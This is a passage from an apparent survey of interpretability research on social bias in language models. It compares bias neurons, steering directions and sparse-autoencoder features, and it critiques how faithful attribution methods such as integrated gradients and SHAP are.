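Union_IG brought the stereotype scores closest to 50 but badly damaged the models. RoBERTa's language modelling score of 30.61 is worse than guessing, meaning that the model usually ranked the nonsense option above a meaningful one. IG² lowered the stereotype scores by 4 to 5 points and the language modelling scores by less than one point. This is good evidence that attributing the gap does less damage than attributing each answer. The language modelling score is a crude check, though, because a model could still rank "soft" above "fish" after losing the information that an actress is a woman.

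Most of the selected neurons were in the last three layers. The twelfth and final layer held 55.7% of them in BERT and 36.4% in RoBERTa. FairBERTa had almost as many bias neurons as RoBERTa (10.06 on average, against 10.35), but 26.0% of FairBERTa's were in the first two layers, compared with 2.9% of RoBERTa's. Liu and colleagues speculate that FairBERTa's training reduced bias by moving these neurons away from the output.

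The late layers may look important partly because of where the researchers measured. They scored neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the group, not at the adjective. In the larger models that Prakash and Lee patched, early feed-forward blocks at the profession word mattered far more than late ones at the last word. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* used a different score on GPT-2 and found candidate neurons in every layer. Of the top 200 in the feed-forward blocks, 33 were in the fifth of the 12 layers and only 11 in the last.

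The number of neurons varied by type of bias. In BERT, the average was 14.57 for ethnicity, 3.49 for politics and only 1.09 for gender. For politics, different templates with the same groups and type of adjective shared 2.31 neurons on average. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons encode bias rather than sentence structure.

But politics prompts shared only 0.01 neurons on average when the groups or the type of adjective changed. Two pairs of groups and six types of adjective give 66 possible comparisons, 30 of which change only the type of adjective. If the average covers all 66, the neurons for "lazy" and "lazier" were almost never the same. That would be strange if the neurons encoded a judgement about a group, and suggests that they may partly depend on the form of the adjective.

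### Bias neurons in four languages

BERT and RoBERTa are small, old models that fill in blanks. Gamboa and colleagues tested whether IG² also works on three newer models that follow instructions, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They turned CrowS-Pairs sentences into questions, such as which word should begin "___ are always too sensitive about things". They removed the absolute value from the formula and subtracted the probability of the less stereotyped answer, "Men", from that of the more stereotyped one, "Women". A positive score means a neuron pushes the model towards the stereotype. For each model, they selected the 500 neurons with the highest scores.

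They compared IG² with activation probability entropy (APE), which looks for neurons that are active mainly on one kind of text. For each neuron, the researcher measures how often its activation is above zero on gender-stereotyping sentences, age-stereotyping sentences, neutral sentences and so on. After rescaling these frequencies to add up to 1, the researcher computes

APE = −Σ p log p

where p is the rescaled frequency for one kind of text. A neuron with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three kinds of text has an entropy of about 0.64. Equal shares give 1.10, the maximum. Gamboa and colleagues kept neurons with very low entropy that were often active on stereotyping sentences.

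APE doesn't use the model's answers, so its evidence is only correlational. Its neutral sentences also came from Wikipedia, as Gamboa and colleagues acknowledge, so a neuron could pass the test by responding to the difference between encyclopedic writing and everyday speech.

To compare the two methods, they set the selected neurons to zero and measured bias on BBQ. They also tested general ability with multiple-choice questions in the same four languages.

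| Model | BBQ bias, unchanged | APE neurons off | IG² neurons off | General accuracy before and after IG² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.47 → 43.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.07 → 52.65 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 40.97 → 39.46 |

IG² reduced bias more than APE in every model and used fewer neurons. APE selected an average of 747 neurons for each type of bias in Llama and more in the other two models. IG² was much slower, though, taking about 9 hours on a graphics processor for Llama, compared with 7 minutes for APE.

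Llama had the largest reduction in bias, from 0.47 to 0.07, but also the largest loss of ability, with accuracy on the general questions falling by more than 10 points. Some of the reduction in bias may reflect this damage, because a model that picked BBQ answers at random would also score about zero. The result for Olmo is smaller but more convincing, because bias fell by about a quarter and accuracy by only 1.5 points.

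The choice of stereotypes may also exaggerate the improvement. The bias scores are weighted averages over the 150 stereotypes that each model showed most strongly before the change. Scores selected for being extreme tend to fall after almost any disturbance. The APE results provide a rough control for this, since bias fell little in Gemma and Olmo when the researchers switched off other neurons.

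As in BERT, most of the neurons were near the output, with a large peak in the last two of Llama's 32 layers. Neurons for disability bias were more common in early layers. The distribution across layers was almost the same in the eight published checkpoints from Olmo's post-training, so post-training seems to have moved the neurons very little.

The neurons for different types of bias overlapped much more than those Liu and colleagues found. Two types shared between 11% and 81% of their 500 neurons, depending on the model and the types compared, whereas two random sets of 500 neurons in Llama would share about 0.1%. Overlap between languages was lower, at 7% to 31%, and Filipino usually shared the least with the others. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that gender, nationality and class are central to how the models represent bias in general.

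Every prompt included an instruction to fill in the first blank with one word, so a simpler possible explanation is that some of the shared neurons help the model follow that instruction or produce a word for a group. Switching off such neurons could also lower accuracy on unrelated questions.

### Interventions just before the output

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) object that IG² can compare only two groups at a time. Someone who studies the pairs driver–doctor and waiter–lawyer learns nothing about bias between drivers and waiters. They also argue that neurons in early layers have too little influence on the output to be useful targets.

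Their first method, Forward-IG, replaces the probability gap with 1 ÷ H, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over all the groups. In the nurse example, counting only "she" and "he", the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, which gives an entropy of 0.37 and a measure of 2.70. An even split would give an entropy of 0.69 and a measure of 1.44, the lowest possible value for two groups. Halving both probabilities leaves the shares unchanged, so this measure avoids one fault of the probability gap.

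Backward-IG works in the other direction, by giving the model sentences that differ only in the group they mention and measuring how much the model's predictions of words such as "gentle" or "nurturing" change between them.

Lin and colleagues apply both methods to the vector that the model's final matrix converts into logits. Their "neurons" are therefore coordinates of the residual stream, not units of a feed-forward block. They also change far more neurons, setting between 10% and 40% of the coordinates to a constant between −2 and 2. They chose the percentage and the constant by trying 20 combinations for each type of bias. Most of the final tests used separate data, but StereoSet had too few religion examples to divide.

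Forward-IG and Backward-IG gave better results than IG² in several tests. On sentences from WinoBias, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the stereotyped answer by 25.3 percentage points. IG² reduced this preference to 14.6 points, Forward-IG to 5.1 and Backward-IG to 1.0. Changing the same number of random coordinates in the same way gave a preference of 25.7 points with the Forward-IG settings and 19.7 with the Backward-IG settings, so the choice of coordinates clearly mattered.

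In Llama-3.2-3B, IG² lowered StereoSet's language modelling score for gender from 97.7 to 66.4. It had lowered the score by less than one point in BERT and RoBERTa, so the small drop in those older models does not generalise to every newer one.

Lin and colleagues also calculated attribution scores for the first layer, which were usually more than 100 times smaller than those for the last. For gender in Llama-3.2-3B, however, Backward-IG lowered the stereotype score from 82.4 to 67.5 when the researchers changed the last layer and to 71.2 when they changed the first. An attribution score can therefore be a poor guide to how much changing a layer will reduce bias.

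A successful intervention at the last layer is also weak evidence of where the model stores a stereotype, because every association has to pass through that layer's vector to affect the next word, wherever it started. The intervention can change what the model writes while leaving the link between "nurse" and "female" intact in the earlier layers.

### When a bias neuron is a gender neuron

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons that represent a whole concept instead of the answer to one prompt. They averaged GPT2-large's final activations over 2,000 biographies of people in stereotypically male professions and did the same for stereotypically female ones. They then fed each average back into the model as if it were a word embedding and switched off the feed-forward neurons one at a time.

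A neuron counts as male if removing it changes the log-probabilities of words such as "he" and "father" more than those of "she" and "mother". This takes one run per neuron, no matter how many biographies are averaged. But the method computes the logits directly from the neuron's layer and skips the layers after it, so it misses indirect effects. Final activations are also an unusual input for a first layer, which normally receives word embeddings.

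Kavuri and colleagues tested the neurons on two tasks. The first required the model to continue biographies with words of the right gender. The second used 561 sentence pairs from IndiBias, a dataset of stereotypes in India, and measured how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence. The ideal rate is 50%.

| Neurons switched off | Right gender, men (%) | Right gender, women (%) | Stereotype preferred (%) |
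|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.37 | 95.08 | 61.3 |
| 1 male | 69.20 | 98.56 | 55.4 |
| 11 male | 5.00 | 99.21 | 50.3 |
| 1 female | 97.64 | 13.93 | 57.0 |
| 11 female | 96.52 | 2.90 | 50.1 |

Switching off 11 neurons nearly eliminated the bias measured in the last column, but the model also almost stopped using male words for men or female words for women. Switching off a single female neuron cut accuracy for women from 95% to 14%. These neurons are important for expressing gender at all, so the experiment located group recognition and not a separate stereotype. A benchmark that only counts preferences between sentences can't distinguish removing a stereotype from removing the ability to express gender.

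*GKnow* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find the 100 highest-scoring neurons for gender predictions based on a word's definition, as with "actress", and the 100 highest-scoring for those based on a stereotype, as with "nurse". The two sets overlapped heavily, so a neuron that passes the IG² test on gender could also be one the model needs to use "actress" correctly.

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) strengthens neurons instead of switching them off. It uses the same kind of attribution to find neurons that encode a model's knowledge of what bias is, for gender, race and religion, and multiplies their activations by a constant. This might reduce biased answers without removing anything the model needs, but it would not identify the neurons behind the stereotype.

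## Directions and sparse features as alternatives to neurons

When Kavuri and colleagues switched off 11 neurons in GPT2-large, the model lost both a set of stereotypes and most of its ability to write "he" about men. A better choice of neurons might have removed the stereotypes without damaging that ability. Or perhaps no choice could have, because a social association is a pattern across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns.

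Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe one such unit in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on tokens with capital letters or numbers. It influenced a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, but the team couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or profession.

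### Two concepts in three neurons

Suppose that three neurons have these activations on three kinds of text:

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actress ("female") | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A hospital ("medical") | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A nurse (both) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, because this imaginary model represents a nurse as both medical and female. No neuron responds to only one concept, and neuron 3 has the same activation for both. A weighted sum of neurons can still separate the concepts. Three times neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives 8 for the actress, 0 for the hospital and 8 for the nurse, so it measures "female" alone. Three times neuron 2 minus neuron 1 measures "medical" in the same way.

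A researcher who wants to remove "female" from the nurse's activations might switch off neuron 1, which responds most to the actress. The activations become (0, 4, 4), the "female" score falls from 8 to −4, and the "medical" score rises from 8 to 12. Subtracting the whole "female" pattern (3, 1, 2) works better because it leaves (1, 3, 2), exactly the hospital's activations.

Two concepts in a model with three neurons could each have their own neuron, but concepts have to share when a model represents more of them than it has neurons. No weighted sums can perfectly separate four concepts in three neurons, so some scores will pick up a little of the other concepts. These errors do little harm if only a few of the concepts occur in any one text. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models pack concepts together in this way, as directions that overlap slightly. Jørgensen and Hansen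 (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat polysemantic neurons as a consequence of having so many concepts in so few dimensions. They add that some researchers dispute the starting assumption that concepts correspond to directions.

### Directions from group averages

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for two groups and subtract:

μ = average activation for group 1 − average activation for group 2

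In the example, comparing texts about women and men that were otherwise identical would give (3, 1, 2), the pattern for "female". If all the women were nurses and the men had nothing to do with medicine, the comparison would give (4, 4, 4), which combines "female" and "medical" equally.

The result generally differs from the weights of a probe, so a direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for inserting it. The sum that measured "female" alone had the weights (3, −1, 0). Adding these to the hospital's activations gives (4, 2, 2), which matches nothing in the table, while adding (3, 1, 2) gives (4, 4, 4), the nurse's activations.

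To insert a concept, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

steered activation = activation + α × μ

At a strength α of 1, steering moves the average of group 2 exactly to the average of group 1. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) cites a benchmark on controlling which language a model writes in, where directions found by subtraction consistently outperformed more complex methods.

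### Sparse autoencoders

Subtraction only works for groups that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one sparse feature, the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x has entries and trained on about 2 billion tokens to minimise

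loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the length of the error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero. In this version, λ is 0.1 and the length of every direction is fixed at 1. Other versions limit the number of active features instead of penalising their total activity.

The nurse's activations, (4, 4, 4), show how the penalty works. Three different sets of features could rebuild them without any error:

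- One feature for each neuron, with activations of 4, 4 and 4. The penalty is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.
- A "female" feature and a "medical" feature, each with an activation of 3.74. The penalty is 0.75.
- A single "nurse" feature with an activation of 6.93. The penalty is 0.69.

Training favours concepts over neurons, as intended, but it favours the single "nurse" feature even more. An autoencoder with enough spare features might learn the "nurse" feature and leave "female" inactive on texts about nurses, even though the model's activations on those texts contain "female". This would hide the kind of association a bias researcher is looking for. Arora and colleagues defend neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and list a similar problem, absorption, among their objections to sparse autoencoders.

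The reconstruction is also imperfect. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. The researchers added the missing part back as an error term to keep the model's behaviour the same, but nobody can interpret that term.

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, used this method to look for social concepts in a small model they had trained on 37 novels by women such as Jane Austen and George Eliot. They labelled 665 short prompts with 11 concepts, including female, marriage and class. "His wife", for example, was labelled marriage, female and male. The number of features that responded selectively to a concept rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, but most were rough detectors. A feature has an average precision of 1 if it ranks every prompt with the concept above every prompt without it. The mean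 in each layer was between 0.22 and 0.27, though a few features exceeded 0.55.

### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used both directions and sparse features to study race in mortgage lending. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma-3-12B could answer only "A" to approve or "B" to deny, because the software blocked every other token.

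Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The gap between the logits of "A" and "B" did not differ significantly by race either. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model was not simply guessing.

Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the two groups' average activations at the last token, just before the answer. The length of this difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it. However, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew only in proportion to the residual stream as a whole, which is weak evidence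 of amplification.

They then steered 100 of the pairs with this difference, one layer at a time, at strengths from 5 to 40. Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with White names in these pairs. Pushing those 32 towards the Black average at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The same push did little in early or late layers. Pushing rejected applications with Black names towards the White average produced few approvals.

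Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. At strength 10 it reversed all 32 approvals, which they take as evidence that the large late difference still matters to the decision and isn't just noise. But the strength multiplies a vector's natural length, and the difference at layer 46 is much longer than the one at layer 24, so adding it at the same strength makes a much larger change. The test therefore doesn't show that the late difference is more effective for its size.

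### Use or only potential

The steering results show that this direction can affect Gemma's decisions, but not that it does so on ordinary applications. Changing the name tests the effect at its natural strength, and it altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, with almost as many changes one way as the other. If the difference is about 1% of the size of the activation, steering at strengths of 5 and 40 adds vectors about 5% and 40% of that size.

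A push that large could disturb the model in ways unrelated to race. The software allowed only "A" or "B", so even a badly disrupted model would still produce one of them. Tripathy and Buckmann found that steering Llama-3.1-8B at sensitive layers left the combined probability of "A" and "B" below one half and didn't reliably reverse decisions.

A placebo test, using differences between names of the same race, reversed far fewer approvals. This is useful evidence that the vector reflects race and not just any change of name. But the placebo vectors were much shorter, so they gave a weaker push at any given strength. Random vectors of the same length as the racial one would better control for the size of the push.

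The results for Qwen2.5-14B make the effect harder to interpret. Without steering, that model also treated the two groups equally, but steering mostly reversed decisions on applications with Black names and was most effective in later layers. If these reversals reflect a learned link between race and creditworthiness, Gemma and Qwen have learned opposite links. It seems at least as likely that strong steering has side effects that vary between models.

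Approval rates could still be equal because two racial effects cancel each other. To test for this, a researcher could remove the difference at its natural size, one layer at a time, and check whether the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" changes. A change would be evidence that Gemma uses the difference. So far, the evidence shows only group recognition, meaning that Gemma distinguishes the two sets of names.

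### A missing race feature

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race with ready-made sparse autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They used regression to estimate how much each feature's activation depended on the applicant's race after controlling for the credit details. The features with the largest differences had no recognisable connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information about race is spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to capture it.

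The 1% figure suggests another possible explanation. An autoencoder is trained to reduce its total error, and leaving out such a small difference adds very little to that error. The language of a text, by contrast, affects almost every word, and sparse features capture it well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wong and colleagues usually found fewer than five features specific to each language. Removing the top two at a given layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on others, although English was an exception. Shan and Mueller also found and ablated sparse features related to race and gender in Gemma-2, so the failure on mortgages may be specific to that task or to the last token.

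### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best evidence for using sparse features to reduce bias comes from Marks and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

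Their method, SHIFT, first used an approximation based on integrated gradients to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier. The researchers then read texts that strongly activated each feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to the profession. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" more likely, so they removed it. Another responded to words such as "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. In total they set 55 features to zero, using only their own judgement and no balanced labels.

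| Classifier | Right profession (%) | Output matches gender (%) | Right profession, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons set to their averages | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 sparse features set to zero | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Sparse features set to zero, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first row implies that the unchanged classifier correctly labeled about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, the figures were about 92% and 84%. Retraining the linear classifier on the original biased biographies, with the features still turned off, brought it close to one trained on balanced data.

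The neurons did worse even though they were selected with the advantage of balanced labels. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose them by inspection, so they used the labels to pick the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender. Machine-learning researchers also rated the units' interpretability from 0 to 100, giving the important sparse features an average of 81.5 and the neurons 36.0.

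But allowing the same number of neurons and features may not be fair, because a sparse feature's direction can involve every coordinate. On a grammar task in the same model, fewer than 100 sparse features explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. A limit of 55 may have been too low for neurons. These "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and feed-forward outputs, not the units inside the feed-forward blocks.

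Many of the features behind the classifier's decisions simply detected gendered pronouns or names. SHIFT therefore removed the classifier's ability to recognize gender, which a chatbot needs even though a profession classifier doesn't.

Later work improved on these results. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 12.5% gain in worst-group accuracy from using a more specialised autoencoder. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer features and less computing time than SHIFT.

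The approach can also fail badly. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from a model that matches images with text. When they used a probe to choose which features to switch off, a measure of gender imbalance in image searches more than doubled, from 0.114 to 0.260. Another selection method reduced the imbalance to 0.061, but the model's score at classifying hair colour in the group where it scored lowest fell from 0.75 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

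### Benchmarks and the reply from neurons

Defenders of neurons can point to two benchmarks from 2025. One of them, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested how well different units capture a variable the model relies on, such as which of two names is the right answer. A researcher picks the units that supposedly hold the variable, replaces their values with those from another prompt and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Sparse features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to train directions that have the right effect when swapped.

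This result favours directions more than neurons. However, the winning method learned from labels, unlike the sparse autoencoders. The four tasks covered names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science, and none concerned social groups. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods in later entries to the same benchmark, so a direction may not be the ideal unit either.

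The other benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), measures steering. A language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it includes a given concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

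Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels were partly to blame. AxBench used feature descriptions written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by comparing when each one was active with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, sparse features came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting. They tested only features that had already scored well on a measure of steering ability, and they tuned the strength for each one separately. Their results therefore show how well the best features can perform, but don't establish whether a feature exists for any particular concept.

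Arora and colleagues attribute the poor results for neurons to where they were measured. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Marks and colleagues, used the output of a feed-forward block, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons before this mixing cut the number of units needed to explain verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of about 100.

A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse features. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant and needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the researchers' version of integrated gradients. It identified about 200 neurons that accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. The preference remained almost intact when the researchers set all the other neurons to their averages, and almost disappeared when they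 set only those 200 to their averages. Unlike sparse features, neurons also leave no reconstruction error and require no extra network.

Besides verb agreement, Arora and colleagues examined a social association. In their example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography, and Llama fills in the gender as "Male". One neuron in layer 24 accounted for 5.2% of the output score on average when the answer was male, and 1.0% when it was not. But its automatically written description refers to gender markers, so it may help the model write "Male" for any reason. Arora and colleagues left further study of this case to later work.

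### A fair test of the right unit

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare feed-forward neurons, sparse features and directions on the same social association in the same model. Every method should use the same labelled examples, because labels helped both distributed alignment search and sparse features. Every method should change the model's activations by the same amount, and by no more than they differ between real prompts. If superposition is the main obstacle, a direction should change the pronoun after "nurse" while leaving medical knowledge intact, and any set of neurons with the same effect on the pronoun should damage that knowledge more. If a small set of feed-forward neurons did just as well, there would be little reason to train an autoencoder for this purpose.

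Even a perfect unit for "female" would not isolate the stereotype. In the example with three neurons, the pattern (3, 1, 2) is correct for "actress", and the stereotype is that the activations for "nurse" contain it too. The test should therefore include both words, along with professions that were not used to choose the units. A successful method would remove the pattern from "nurse" and leave it in "actress", which probably means changing the part of the model that adds "female" to "nurse".

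The best unit may also depend on the purpose. Someone who already knows which groups to compare can find a direction by subtraction in minutes. Sparse features are more useful for discovering an association nobody thought to look for, if the autoencoder has captured it.

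## Do attribution scores show what the model relied on?

Suppose a hate-speech classifier flags a harmless comment, and an attribution method gives the word "Muslim" a score near zero. The score must be faithful for an auditor to conclude that the classifier didn't rely on the word, and researchers disagree about how to check faithfulness.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effect of each change within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the changed inputs. By this standard, gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the effect of much smaller changes than the ones people care about. Methods that delete words fail the second because the altered text is unlike anything in training. Faithfulness also depends on the specific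 change, so a score that predicts the effect of deleting "Muslim" may be useless for predicting the effect of replacing it with "Christian".

### The baseline changes the scores

For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), integrated gradients gave each feature a score of 3 with (0, 0) as the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 1), the line to the input passes through the points (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The gradient for x₁ is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, and x₁ rises by 1, so it scores 1 × 2 = 2. The gradient for x₂ is 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and x₂ rises by 2, so it scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The features no longer look equally important, even though only the baseline changed. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first divides up a rise in the output from 0 to 6, and the second a rise from 1 to 6.

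The same thing can mislead an auditor. Imagine two classifiers that give a comment these probabilities of being hateful:

| | With "Muslim" | With "Christian" | Without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Classifier B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the shortened comment as the baseline, "Muslim" scores 0.4 in classifier A and 0 in classifier B, even though only B treats the two religions differently. With the "Christian" comment as the baseline, the scores are 0 for A and 0.4 for B, which is what the auditor wanted to know. As with the nurse and doctor sentences, though, the auditor could learn the same thing by running each classifier on both comments and comparing the outputs.

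### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about such failures that covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if features contribute separately to the output, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

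Three functions that equal 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2, illustrate the problem. The first rises to 1 by x = 1 and then stays flat, the second rises steadily by 0.5 per unit, and the third rises to 2 by x = 1 and then falls by 1 per unit. Completeness gives x a score of 1 in every case. The gradients at x = 2 are 0, 0.5 and −1, correctly showing that a small increase in x would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. Sundararajan and colleagues used the first function as evidence against gradients, but which method looks better depends on whether one asks about the whole distance from the baseline or only about the neighbourhood of the input.

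Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any score and any behaviour near the input, a model exists that has both. A user who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell one behaviour from another:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a user wants a rule to separate models that ignore a feature from models that respond to it. If the rule has at least a 70% chance of correctly identifying each model that ignores the feature, then for some models that respond to it, the rule has at most about a 30% chance of detecting this, which is no better than flagging 30% of models at random.

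The theorem applies under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the input, and the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with bends elsewhere. Neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

The proof assumes that features vary continuously, which words do not. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few possible values. That would cover replacing "Muslim" with any of many other words, but not keeping or deleting the word, which is a choice between only two values.

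The theorem also describes the worst case, which real training might avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the experiments used text, so we still don't know how often the same failure occurs with language models.

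Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. They estimate that checking ten numerical features for sensitivity could take about 20,000 runs. Replacing group words takes far fewer, because an auditor may need only a few dozen alternatives.

### Randomising the weights

If attribution scores reflect what a model has learned, they should change when a researcher replaces the model's weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing this by randomizing the weights, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the scores before and after. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods for images, including guided backpropagation, do not depend on the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends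 on the task, and guided backpropagation passed its redesigned tests.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the idea to text. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both to classify financial headlines, film reviews and biographies. They then trained a second copy of each model, starting its top layers from different random weights, and it made nearly the same predictions as the first. They also made an "untrained" copy by replacing the weights of the top layers with random numbers.

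The table shows how much two models agreed on which words scored in the top quarter. The overlap is the number of words in both top quarters divided by the number in at least one, so two quarters chosen at random would overlap by about 14%. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Two trained models (%) | Trained and untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
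| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Only SHAP clearly distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. However, the untrained copy kept the trained model's encoder, the large part of the network that turns words into vectors. Gradients pass through the encoder, so we should expect some overlap between the two models' scores even from a faithful method.

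The differences between the trained models are also hard to interpret. Implementation invariance doesn't require equal scores here, because the models agreed on most test examples but not all. Even when they gave the same answer, they may have relied on different words.

### Deleting high-scoring words

The usual test of faithfulness removes the highest-scoring words and checks whether the output changes. Zafar and colleagues replaced words in order of their scores until BERT classified a film review differently. On one dataset, this meant replacing 10% of the words with SHAP, 39% with integrated gradients and 58% with random scores. The test favors SHAP because SHAP also calculates its scores by removing words.

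The main objection to deletion tests is that they produce unnatural text. A model may change its prediction because half the text is missing, regardless of which words were removed. Some researchers therefore keep each word with a probability equal to its score instead of deleting the top-scoring words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more words. With Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores got the better result (0.132 against 0.089).

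Huang and Chan's corrected test makes every method keep the same expected share of words. One measure checks whether the high-scoring words are enough to preserve the output. Integrated gradients averaged 0.50 and 0.46 on the two models tested, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. Another measure is how much the output changes without those words. Integrated gradients averaged 0.86 and 0.50, compared with 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above one half. Huang and Chan concede that their test still feeds the model unnatural inputs, because it sets the vectors of removed words to zero.

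Replacing one group word with another mostly avoids this problem, since a comment about Christians is as ordinary as one about Muslims.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5, so two methods often gave quite different accounts of the same prediction. The paper argues that we should not expect agreement, because many of these methods calculate different quantities. It considers disagreement informative only when the methods share a baseline, a way of removing features and a definition of the output. This is a good defence of the methods, but the auditor still has to work out which quantity answers the question.

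Mamalakis and colleagues treat the variation as a fault. For models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease, they train a network to produce scores close to a weighted average of the scores from six methods. They judge the result by how stable and concentrated the scores are, not by whether the scores predict the effect of changing the input. Agreement reached this way is not evidence that the scores are faithful, because the average can also be wrong.

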